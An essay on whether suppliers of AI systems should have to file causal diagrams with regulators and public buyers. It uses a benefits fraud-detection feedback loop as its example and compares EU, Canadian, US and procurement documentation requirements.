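# Causal diagrams as required documentation in AI procurement and regulatory filings

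## The proposal and the terms it needs

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, each running from one variable to another that it directly affects. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these diagrams to state their assumptions before they estimate an effect. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) apply this practice to AI regulation. They propose that an institution publish its diagram before deployment so that it cannot pick a convenient causal explanation afterwards. The wider policy question is whether suppliers of AI systems should have to file a causal diagram with a public authority. The diagram would show what the system optimises, which inputs it uses and how its outputs change the data it later learns from.

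### A benefits agency buys a fraud detector

A benefits agency that receives far more claims than it can check might buy a system that scores each new claim for fraud. The supplier has trained the system on old claims and investigators' decisions about them. Investigators check the claims with the highest scores and record whether they found fraud, and the supplier retrains the system on these findings once a year. Nobody checks the other claims, so nobody learns whether they were fraudulent. If the system gives low scores to some type of fraud, investigators don't find it, and the next version has no new examples from which to learn to detect it. This is a feedback loop, a path by which a system's outputs change the data it later receives.

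The example is invented but closely resembles a real system. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the British government's register of algorithms, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes a model that scores requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. The department paid out 1.4 million such advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024/25. It built the model itself and trained it on the outcomes of past requests. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. The department retrains the model when its performance drops or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. It also mixes a random control group into the referrals, and staff don't see the scores and aren't told which cases the model picked.

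The buyer in the example needs to know the system's objective, the quantity that the supplier trains it to maximise. That objective may well be agreement with past investigators, whereas the agency wants to stop fraud without delaying honest claimants. A procurement officer needs to see this difference to account for it in the contract. Some buyers know much less about their systems. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that the District of Columbia's human services department adopted a fraud-detection system from Thomson Reuters and had no documents on accuracy testing when it answered a records request.

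A regulator has to find out the routes by which a characteristic such as nationality can affect a model's score, and what would change if the agency dropped an input. DWP reported in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although staff rejected referred requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. These figures do not show which route produced the difference in referrals. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality in the same process. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA used stakeholders' reports and open sources, sought assurance from DWP, and took no further action.

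Outside critics, such as a claimant's lawyer or a campaign group, also need to be able to point to where harm might arise without having the code. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields that the department had redacted in its public entry, and quoted Amnesty International's worry that it may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department says it redacted the fields because the details could help fraudsters.

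### What an arrow means, and what a missing arrow means

An arrow from A to B means that changing A, while every other variable in the diagram stays fixed, may change B. It doesn't specify the size or sign of the effect. Leaving the arrow out makes a much stronger claim, that changing A makes no difference to B when the other variables are fixed. The blog post *Causal Diagrams* (2018) quotes the sociologist Felix Elwert, who says that the arrows an analyst draws represent ignorance and the missing ones "definitive claims of knowledge". A supplier that files a sparse diagram is therefore making many claims, perhaps without noticing, and could avoid nearly all of them by drawing an arrow between every pair of variables.

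In the benefits example, a supplier might draw one arrow from the score to whether investigators check the claim, another from the check to whether they record fraud, and a third from actual fraud to recorded fraud. If the supplier draws no arrow directly from the score to recorded fraud, it is claiming that the score influences findings only by determining which claims are checked. That is plausible if investigators never see the score. But if a score of 0.97 appears at the top of the case file, an investigator may well look harder. The diagram would then contain an omission, which is an arrow or variable that exists in the real system but is missing from the filed version. DWP's practice of hiding the score from staff can be read as a measure to prevent this direct influence.

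Leaving a variable out of a causal diagram also makes an assumption. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in their review of the field, *Causal Inference*, that the usual reading of a diagram assumes no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two variables in it. That assumption could fail if overworked staff at a regional office both enter claims with gaps and investigate them in a hurry. A careful drafter would add the office's workload to the diagram even though nobody has measured it.

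The arrows in a standard causal diagram may not run in a circle. The drafter has to unroll the annual retraining through time, so that this year's findings affect next year's model, whose scores affect next year's findings. (Causal loop diagrams, a different tool, do allow circles.)

### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose investigators record fraud in 90 of 1,000 claims that the system picked, and in 30 of another 1,000 that the agency picked by lottery from all claims. The figures are made up, but the ratio is realistic, since DWP says its model is around three times as effective as the random control group.

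Before the lottery, every checked claim was one the system had picked, so 9% is the rate of recorded fraud among claims *observed* to get a check. The lottery's 3% estimates what the agency would find, per claim, if it *made* investigators check every claim with the same care. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes the difference as follows:

P(fraud recorded | checked) = 0.09

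P(fraud recorded | do(checked)) = 0.03

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. On the diagram, an intervention removes the arrows into that variable, so the lottery removes the arrow from score to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human action, so a software fault that referred claims at random would also count as one.

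More data of the first kind would not have produced the second number. In Pearl's medical example, a doctor cannot learn from the joint statistics of diseases and symptoms alone whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. That knowledge must come from an experiment or from an assumption about what causes what, and a causal diagram is a way to write such assumptions down.

A structural causal model goes further than the diagram and gives each variable a function. In the formal definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take from Pearl, it has four parts: a set of outside factors, a set of modelled variables, a function that fixes each modelled variable's value from its direct causes and its own outside factor, and a probability distribution over the outside factors. Pearl's smallest example, which goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, has a disease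 of severity x and a symptom of severity y:

x = u<sub>X</sub>

y = βx + u<sub>Y</sub>

The number β is the strength of the effect, and the two u terms stand for everything else that influences the disease and the symptom. The diagram is a single arrow from disease to symptom.

Suppose the symptom is fever, β is 1, and the two u terms are independent draws from the same distribution, with an average of zero. A doctor who observes a fever of 2 should, on average, attribute half of it to the disease and half to other things, so the expected value of x is 1. Now suppose that a hot bath forces the patient's fever to 2. Everitt and colleagues represent an intervention by replacing the variable's function with a constant, so the second equation becomes y = 2 and the first stays the same. The expected value of x is then 0, because heating someone does not give them the disease. Setting x to 2 instead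 would bring the average fever to 2. The same two equations give all three answers, and the two interventions have different effects because y is a function of x and not the reverse.

The proposed duty covers the diagram but not the functions, which limits the questions a filing could settle. A claimant may ask, "Would you have investigated me if I had been British?" Wang and colleagues class such questions as counterfactual because they concern what would have happened to one individual, given what did happen. They give the example of a $10,000 prize for calling a coin toss. Guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference to expected winnings over all tosses, but a person who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Answering counterfactual questions usually requires stronger assumptions, often untestable ones, that a diagram alone does not supply. An enriched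 version, called a causal influence diagram, also marks the system's decisions and objective, but it still omits the functions.

### Architecture and data-flow diagrams

Suppliers already draw many diagrams. A software architecture diagram shows components and their connections, such as a claims database, a scoring service and the screen on which investigators open cases. A data-flow diagram shows what information passes between them. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) is a simple example of the second type. Its six steps show historical claims going into an algorithm, scores coming out, high scores going to a human reviewer, and the outcome of the review going back into the algorithm. It shows that the process runs in a loop. But its arrows mean "goes to" or "happens next", so they don't show whether a referral itself changes what the department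 records, or what happens to fraud in claims that no one reviews.

Data flow and causal effect can each occur without the other. The claims database may send a field to a scoring service that gives it no weight, so the data flows but has no effect. Or a newspaper may report a wave of prosecutions and lead some people to stop claiming, which changes the next training set although no component of the system passed anything to another.

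Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a case that shows how a causal diagram differs from a drawing of the sequence of steps. An AI system runs four steps in order. The second retrieves a value, and the fourth acts on it, following the value nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome depends half on the retrieval directly and half on the action. The first and third steps also run but affect nothing. A drawing of the sequence would show all four steps in a row, joined by arrows. A causal diagram would have only three arrows, from retrieval to action and from each of those to the outcome, and would leave the first and third steps unconnected.

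The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe how software components "build on or feed into each other". Mahale objects that this describes the pipeline in general but doesn't record what caused a particular output. A causal diagram would not fix this, because it is also a general description. Someone contesting a single decision would still need logs.

### Three things people call an audit

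*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against set standards. This definition covers both examining paperwork and testing a system, and in the paper's account of the AI Act, the independent assessors that member states appoint do both. So the claim that a diagram would make a system "auditable" can mean at least three different things: that auditors could read the diagram, find errors in it, or test it against the system.

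The filed diagram for the benefits system might show that blank boxes on the form affect the score, but show no path to it from a claimant's first language.

*Reading* a diagram means understanding what it claims. For example, a council member studies the diagram and correctly reports that, according to the supplier, language has no influence on the score. She does not yet know whether the supplier is right.

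A caseworker can find errors in the diagram without touching the software. For example, he may remember that people who fill in the form in their second language leave more boxes blank. If the diagram has no arrow from language to blank boxes, and so no path through them to the score, that is probably an omission.

*Testing.* An engineer with access to the system gives it pairs of claims that are identical except that one has a box left blank, and compares the scores. She then checks the agency's records to see whether blanks are more common among second-language claimants, and whether language still predicts blanks after accounting for other likely causes.

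An experiment in which volunteers correctly answer questions about a diagram tests only whether they can read it. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions, and it distinguishes static documents from traces that auditors collect from the live system. A filed diagram is a static document, and by this definition an inaccurate one adds nothing to auditability, however easy it is to read.

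### The case for a duty, in five premises

The argument that suppliers should have to file causal diagrams rests on five claims.

1. Present documents leave the causal structure out. Impact assessments, technical files and model cards (short reports on a model's uses, data, performance and limits) may list the inputs and give accuracy figures without anyone having written down what affects what. If they do contain this information, the new filing is a duplicate.
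2. A diagram states the structure in a form that supports conclusions. Readers must be able to work out something from the arrows, such as whether the system could gain by influencing its own future data, that they would not get as reliably from a page of prose.
3. Someone can check the diagram against the system. Otherwise a supplier could file a flattering picture and nobody would be able to show that it was false.
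4. The people who receive the diagram can criticise it. Many of them will be non-specialists, that is, procurement officers, lawyers, council members and campaigners with no training in causal modelling.
5. A duty to file would yield accurate diagrams at a bearable cost. The cost includes drafting and updating, and also whatever the diagram gives away to competitors or to people who want to cheat the system.

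The third and fourth can partly substitute for each other. A regulator with full access and good tests needs alert caseworkers less, and alert caseworkers can catch some errors where no one has access. The first, second and fifth have no substitute. The fifth also needs its own kind of evidence because it concerns what suppliers do under compulsion. Diagrams that researchers draw voluntarily for published papers are a poor guide to that.

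## What regulators require in filings and impact assessments

Current documents may leave out the causal structure, depending on what the law requires suppliers and users of AI systems to record. A useful filing for the benefits agency's fraud detector would state the objective, the inputs, the feedback loops, and how these affect one another. It may or may not have to include a diagram.

The table below covers nine sets of requirements. Three come from the EU's AI Act: the supplier's technical file, the instructions for the buyer, and a public body's assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. A fourth applies to makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, who can follow an EU Code of Practice. Canada's federal departments fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions, and California's privacy regulator requires risk assessments from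 businesses. At the US federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical devices on their applications, the health department lists "source attributes" that patient-record software must support, and bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011.

| Requirement | Objective | Inputs | Feedback loops | How these affect one another | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
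| EU AI Act, technical file | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly: links between software components, relevance of parameters | No |
| EU AI Act, instructions for use | No, only intended purpose | When appropriate | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, rights assessment | No | No | No | Partly: risks of harm to groups | No |
| EU rules and Code for general-purpose models | Yes | In general terms | No | Partly: pathways to harm | No |
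| Canada, impact assessment | No, only reasons for automating | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, risk assessment | No, only purpose of processing | Categories of personal data | No | Partly: the system's "logic" | No |
| FDA guidance (recommended) | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Partly: planned retraining | Partly: software modules and data flows | Yes, of the software |
| US health-IT source attributes | No, only purpose | Partly | No | No | No |
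| US bank guidance, 2011 text | No, only purpose | Yes | No | Partly: theory and logic | No |

### The EU technical file

A supplier has to keep a technical file only if its system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that picks claims for investigation is close to this description but doesn't clearly fit it, because an investigator makes the decision afterwards. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on benefits has no such exemption, which somewhat weakens the case for exempting a system that picks claims. A supplier could still argue that choosing whom to check is not evaluating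 eligibility, and if that argument succeeded, none of the act's duties on high-risk systems would apply to it.

If the system is high-risk, the act requires its file to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" (the full list of required contents is available online as the European Commission's *Annex IV*). The claim that present documents omit the objective is therefore wrong about this file. The annex doesn't require a formula or any particular precision, so how much a reader learns from the entry depends on the supplier's wording. "Detecting fraudulent claims" and "predicting whether past investigators would have recorded fraud" could both describe the benefits system, but only the second shows how the objective differs from what the agency wants.

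The same item calls for the system's general logic, the assumptions behind its design, and "the relevance of the different parameters". By "parameters" the drafters probably meant the inputs, although engineers usually use the word for the numbers a model learns, and there can be millions of them. A supplier might therefore file a ranking of inputs, with boxes left blank on the form at the top and length of time at an address further down. The ranking would show a regulator which inputs move the score, but not that people who fill in the form in their second language leave more boxes blank, because the item doesn't cover what affects the inputs.

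The annex also requires suppliers to describe the software architecture. Many will draw it as boxes and arrows, though prose would satisfy the requirement. The only pictures the annex mentions are photographs or illustrations showing the external features, markings and internal layout of products that contain the AI system.

Article 15(4) explicitly covers feedback loops. Suppliers must design systems that continue to learn after going on the market to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any remaining loop with suitable measures. The article doesn't require suppliers to describe the loop, but Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with all the requirements for high-risk systems, including this one, so the supplier of a learning system has to write something. It could describe only the remedy, for example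 "We add a random sample of claims to each year's training data." A regulator would learn from this that a loop exists and what the supplier does about it, but not which types of fraud the loop tends to hide or whether the sample is large enough to catch them.

Whether the benefits system "continues to learn" is also debatable, since it learns only when it is retrained each year. On a narrow reading, Article 15(4) applies only to systems that update themselves in use.

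Article 10, on training data, has no such limit. Suppliers must examine their data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and must formulate assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. A conscientious supplier would have to admit that its data measure *recorded* fraud, mostly in claims that an earlier version of the system picked. Under Annex IV, suppliers must also describe how they obtained and selected their data. A supplier could document most of the loop by following these provisions, but the information would be scattered across the file. A supplier that hadn't thought about the loop could fill in every heading without mentioning it.

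### What the buyer receives and what it writes

The supplier keeps the file available to national authorities for ten years. For a benefits system, the supplier also assesses its own compliance, so an outsider might never open the file unless an authority asks for it.

The buyer receives the instructions for use under Article 13. These contain the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. The intended purpose of the benefits system is to select claims for checking, but the list doesn't include what the supplier trained the system to maximise. A procurement officer could receive complete and lawful instructions without learning that objective, although a regulator could look it up. Contract terms may give the buyer more information.

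Under Article 27, the agency, as a public body, must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before deploying it. The assessment covers the processes in which the agency will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, human oversight, and what will happen if the risks materialise. An official could explain under "processes" that investigators' findings go back to the supplier as training data, but Article 27 doesn't mention retraining, inputs or the objective. The agency must take the supplier's instructions into account when it identifies risks, so whatever the supplier left out of them is likely to be missing from the assessment too.

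The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results using a template, and the EU's AI Office has to write the questionnaire for that template. Including one question about what happens to the system's outputs would help considerably to fill this gap, without a change in the law.

### What applies in December 2026

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) and the Parliament, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

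If a supplier put a system into service before the duties start, the act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. New training data alone would probably not count as a significant design change, so if the benefits agency switches its system on in spring 2027, the supplier could retrain it in 2028, 2029 and 2030 before having to produce a technical file.

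The Omnibus left Annex IV and Articles 13 and 15 as they were. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time. That is a fair description of what happened to the documentation duties, with a few exceptions:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design.
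- A public body may refer to its data protection assessment, or paste in parts of it, instead of writing the same thing again in its rights assessment.
- Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

The Omnibus also repeats the phrase about outputs that influence future inputs in a new Article 4a, which allows suppliers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, give the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. The article expressly creates no duty, so it adds no documentation requirements, but it does remove one excuse for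 not checking whether a characteristic such as ethnicity affects a score.

Requiring causal diagrams in the technical file might not need new legislation. Article 11(3) lets the Commission amend Annex IV when, because of technical progress, the file would otherwise lack information needed to assess compliance. Parliament and the Council can each block such an amendment within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission would have to argue that nobody can properly assess compliance with, say, Article 15(4) without a diagram, which would be hard because a good page of prose might be enough.

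Technical standards could also settle, in practice, how suppliers describe a system's logic or its loops, because a supplier that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

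### General-purpose models and pathways to harm

The duties on general-purpose models are in force, unlike those on high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that new models must comply from 2 August 2025 and that enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The act requires makers of these models to document what a model is designed to optimise for, and the wording of this requirement is nearly the same as for high-risk systems. Makers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

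The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is the part of the Code closest to a causal diagram. It covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios, then gathers background information, tests the model, models the risk and estimates its size. It keeps monitoring the model after release. The Code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise.

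A pathway of this kind is a causal chain, and each step could be drawn as an arrow. A company might write that a model gives a novice advice on growing a pathogen, that the advice replaces skills that used to take years to acquire, and that more people could therefore cause an outbreak. A critic could then ask whether lack of skill was what held people back, or whether access to materials matters more.

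Even so, a company can comply with the Code without producing a causal diagram. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, and it prescribes no form for the pathways, so a company may use a table, a tree or a few paragraphs. The pathways run from a capability of the model to harm, and they need not include the training objective or the effect of the model's outputs on its later training data.

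The company has to put its analysis into a Safety and Security Model Report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report describes how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks, and it goes to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the company must repeat the process before other major deployment decisions, such as a significant update. CSET considers the code's Safety and Security chapter far more demanding than industry practice at the time.

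The safety chapter wouldn't help the benefits agency, since it applies to models and not to AI systems built for a particular use. But it shows that European regulators are willing to ask companies to explain what leads to what, at least where they fear a catastrophe.

### Canada, California and US federal agencies

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire of about a hundred questions that federal departments complete under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The answers produce a score that determines which of four levels of safeguards the department must adopt. The questions cover the reasons for automating, the type of decision, the people it affects, and the source and sensitivity of the data. Departments must also publish the results, which gives campaigners far more to read than the EU's technical file does.

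The questionnaire is useful for assessing how much is at stake, but it contains little about mechanism. A department can tick "backlog of cases" as its reason for automating without specifying the system's objective. The question about feedback covers only comments from the system's users, so a department could truthfully answer yes without disclosing that its system learns from its own selections. The Treasury Board amended the directive in 2025, but the assessment is still not an account of causes.

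California's rules apply to businesses, so they could cover a public benefits agency's supplier but not the agency itself. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and the specific duties on automated decisions start a year later. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must assess the risks. It must state the purpose of the processing in specific terms, the categories of personal information, the technology's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output.

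A regulator could interpret "logic" and "assumptions" broadly. A business that assumes neighbourhood doesn't affect anyone's score through another variable has made a causal assumption, which arguably belongs in the assessment. But the regulations don't require the business to look for such assumptions. The business also routinely submits only summary information, and provides the full assessment only if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it.

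The FDA comes closest to asking for the objective in a form a statistician would accept. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommends that applicants describe a model's inputs and outputs, how they selected its features and, where appropriate, the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises. The loss function would show much more clearly than a statement of purpose whether a model was trained to find tumours or to agree with the radiologists who labelled the scans.

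The FDA is also the only regulator in the table that asks for a diagram. Its 2023 guidance on software in medical devices recommends an architecture diagram showing the modules, the interfaces and the data flow between them. Such a diagram would leave out effects that occur outside the software, such as a change in what radiologists find because they examine scans more carefully when the device marks them as urgent.

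Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to a model, including retraining. Manufacturers describe the new data, the training method and the tests that a new version must pass, but they can do this without considering whether the device's earlier outputs shaped the new data.

The health department's source attributes resemble a long model card. Under a rule that applied from January 2025, certified software for patient records must let users see 31 facts about a predictive tool, including its purpose, its out-of-scope uses, how well its training data match the setting where it will be used, and its update schedule. Developers must disclose whether the tool uses certain patient characteristics, such as race or language, as inputs. A doctor can learn from this whether language is an input, but not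 whether it affects the result indirectly through missing entries in the record. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of a wider cut in its certification rules.

Bank supervisors took a more open-ended approach. In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency expected banks to document a model's purpose, design, theory and logic in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its limits and its assumptions. People other than the developers then had to challenge its conceptual soundness. Under this guidance, an examiner could reasonably have asked why a bank believed that one variable affected another, and a causal diagram would have been a good answer. But the guidance didn't require one, and a bank could also satisfy it with a well-tested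 statistical relationship. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they could adapt this work to their size and didn't have to validate every model each year.

### Does handing over a formula explain a decision?

All these documents describe a system in general terms. EU data protection law separately gives a person turned down by a computer the right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what that person must receive.

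A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The customer asked for information about the logic behind the score. The administrative court in Vienna thought she should receive at least the data used for the score, the mathematical formula and the specific values used in it, and it referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

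According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In paragraph 59, which Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* highlights, the Court held that merely communicating a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. Earlier guidelines from data protection authorities had suggested only that companies didn't need to disclose the full algorithm. After the ruling, disclosing it is also not enough to meet the duty to explain.

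The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that one way to do this might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The ruling doesn't mention causal diagrams, but its reasoning applies to them fairly directly. The Court's test concerns what the recipient can do with the explanation, however exact the notation. An agency that answered a claimant's request with a graph of forty variables and no commentary would probably fail for the same reason as one that sent a formula, because an untrained reader could neither understand the decision from it nor challenge it. A sparse diagram of six variables, with a paragraph on what each arrow means, might well pass.

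A diagram would also be the wrong tool for the comparison that the Court suggested, which requires the scoring model. To tell a claimant that her score would have been 0.4 instead of 0.9 if she had filled in two blank boxes, the agency can change those two entries, leave the others alone and run the model again. A diagram without functions shows that the blanks may affect the score, but not by how much. The diagram would help with a question the Court didn't raise, about what would have happened if the claimant herself had been different. If German had been her first language, she might have left fewer boxes blank and described her rent more clearly. Rerunning the model with one altered field cannot show the effect of several inputs changing together.

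The ruling is more favourable to the proposal on filings to authorities. A company that invokes a trade secret may have to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved. The Court's reasoning does not prevent a regulator from demanding a formal document that would be useless to most claimants. A legislature could follow the same division by requiring the supplier to file a full diagram with the regulator and give the claimant a plain account of her own case, but it could not let the diagram replace that account.

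### The gap that remains

EU rules require the technical file to state the system's objective and inputs and, for some systems, to include some information about feedback loops. The FDA recommends similar documentation, along with a drawing of the software. For these two regimes, the first premise in the case for requiring causal diagrams is too broad, because a new filing would partly repeat what suppliers are already required or advised to write.

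None of the nine regimes, however, requires the filer to state variable by variable what affects what, and none requires a causal diagram. In the benefits example, a supplier could comply with every EU provision and still leave out three things:

- what affects the inputs before they reach the system, such as the effect of a claimant's first language on blank boxes;
- how a score changes what investigators look for and record, and through those records the next version of the model;
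- which effects the supplier believes to be absent, such as any influence of the score on an investigator who has already opened the case.

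## What vendors tell public buyers

A public buyer can ask a supplier for more information than the law requires. The benefits agency could refuse to buy the fraud detector until the supplier explained what it trained the system to maximise and what it does with investigators' findings. Ordinarily, the agency puts questions in its call for bids, the supplier answers them and attaches its standard documents, and they sign a contract. In some countries the agency also publishes an entry on a public register. Any of these documents could fill gaps in the legal filings if someone asks for the missing information.

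### Model cards and system cards

The supplier's standard document may be a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed these cards so that buyers and policymakers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists a card's nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (groups and conditions for which results may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses (the results for each factor), ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the model details include the version, release date, type of model and licence, and the ethical considerations include any use of sensitive data and the risks the developer foresees.

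A model card has no section for the model's objective. A supplier could state it under model details, but a card that omitted it would still look complete. The metrics section is a poor substitute, because a supplier can train a model to maximise one quantity and report another. The card has no section for inputs either. A conscientious supplier might well describe a feedback loop under training data or caveats.

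Datasheets and data cards, which describe data instead of models, are a better place to document part of the loop. They cover how and why someone collected the data, so the supplier of the benefits system would have a reason to mention that an earlier version had picked most of the claims.

The original model card suited small models with one job, like those in its two worked examples, which detected smiles and toxic comments. Developers of the largest language models now publish system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages. Most of those pages report tests of what the model can do, whether it helps people cause serious harm, how it behaves when given the chance to misbehave, and how well its safeguards work. System cards usually describe the training only in outline.

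An agency might buy an assistant for caseworkers that a small supplier built on one of these models. The system card would contain a good deal about the model but nothing about benefit claims, because the developer didn't know anyone would use the model for them. The supplier may not be able to fill the gap. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors said they often had no access to the training data or internal workings of models they had bought from someone else.

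### The GovAI FactSheet

American local governments have written their own questionnaire, the AI FactSheet. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* traces it to vendors' reluctance to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023. The resulting group, the GovAI Coalition, published the FactSheet in March 2024 and counted more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. Some agencies include the FactSheet in their calls for bids and others use it in early conversations. The coalition keeps a registry of completed ones.

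The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is more useful than a model card for finding a feedback loop. Vendors must list the system's inputs and outputs, and state how often they add training data, how often they update the model, and whether the user can stay on the old version. Two questions cover whether decisions that humans override help to calibrate the system later. But if a fraud detection system gives a claim a low score and nobody reviews the claim, nobody will override the score. A vendor can therefore answer both questions fully without mentioning the fraud that the system misses.

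The vendor could also describe the whole loop in the row on bias, which lists "detection bias" as an example. This bias arises when people look harder at some cases and therefore find more in them, as happens with high-scoring claims. A vendor that didn't know the term would probably write about age and race instead.

For the objective, the nearest row is "Purpose", which covers what the system does and why. "Finding likely fraud" would be a complete answer.

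### The benefits system on both forms

Suppose the supplier fills in both forms honestly and with ordinary care. The entries below are invented. The model card might look like this:

| Section | The supplier's entry | What the buyer still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 4, decision trees, retrained every January | What quantity the training maximises |
| Intended use | Ranks new claims so that investigators can check the riskiest first | Whether a high score makes investigators look harder |
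| Factors | Region and age group | Whether results differ by first language |
| Metrics | Share of checked claims with recorded fraud | How much fraud the system misses |
| Evaluation data | Claims investigated last year | How well it works on claims it would not have picked |
| Training data | Claims investigated in the past five years, with the findings | How many of these an earlier version picked |
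| Quantitative analyses | Fraud recorded in 90 of 1,000 checked claims, with similar rates in every region | What random checks would have found |
| Ethical considerations | Nationality and first language are not inputs | Which inputs carry information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Accuracy may fall if claimants change their behaviour | Whether the system itself changes behaviour or records |

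The FactSheet has more than twice as many questions, but these six rows matter most here:

| Row | The supplier's entry | What the buyer still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finds likely fraud in benefit claims | Whether the system predicts fraud or investigators' past decisions |
| Training data | Investigated claims, with new findings added every January | What kinds of fraud are missing from them |
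| Inputs and outputs | Forty fields, including a count of blank boxes; a score from 0 to 1 | Why some claimants leave boxes blank |
| Update procedure | A new version each January; the agency may keep the old one for three months | Whether scores changed because fraud did or because investigators checked different claims |
| Bias | No large differences by age or region | Whether first language affects scores through blank boxes |
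| Robustness | Yes, when investigators find no fraud, that finding goes into the next training set | What happens after a wrongly low score |

A procurement officer with enough time could work out the loop by combining the entries on intended use, training data and updates. The first premise in the case for a duty is that present documents leave out the causal structure. That is only partly true of the loop, because the documents contain the facts but don't connect them. The officer could not work out the objective this way. "Investigated claims, with the findings" suggests that the system learns to predict findings, but the supplier might have given more weight to large overpayments or to cases that investigators can close quickly.

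The supplier may not know everything in the right-hand columns. It has no particular reason to know why people who fill in the form in their second language leave boxes blank, though a caseworker might. The agency's own screens and instructions also partly determine whether a score changes how closely an investigator looks. A supplier asked to draw the whole causal diagram would have to guess at these arrows or get them from the agency.

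### American federal contracts

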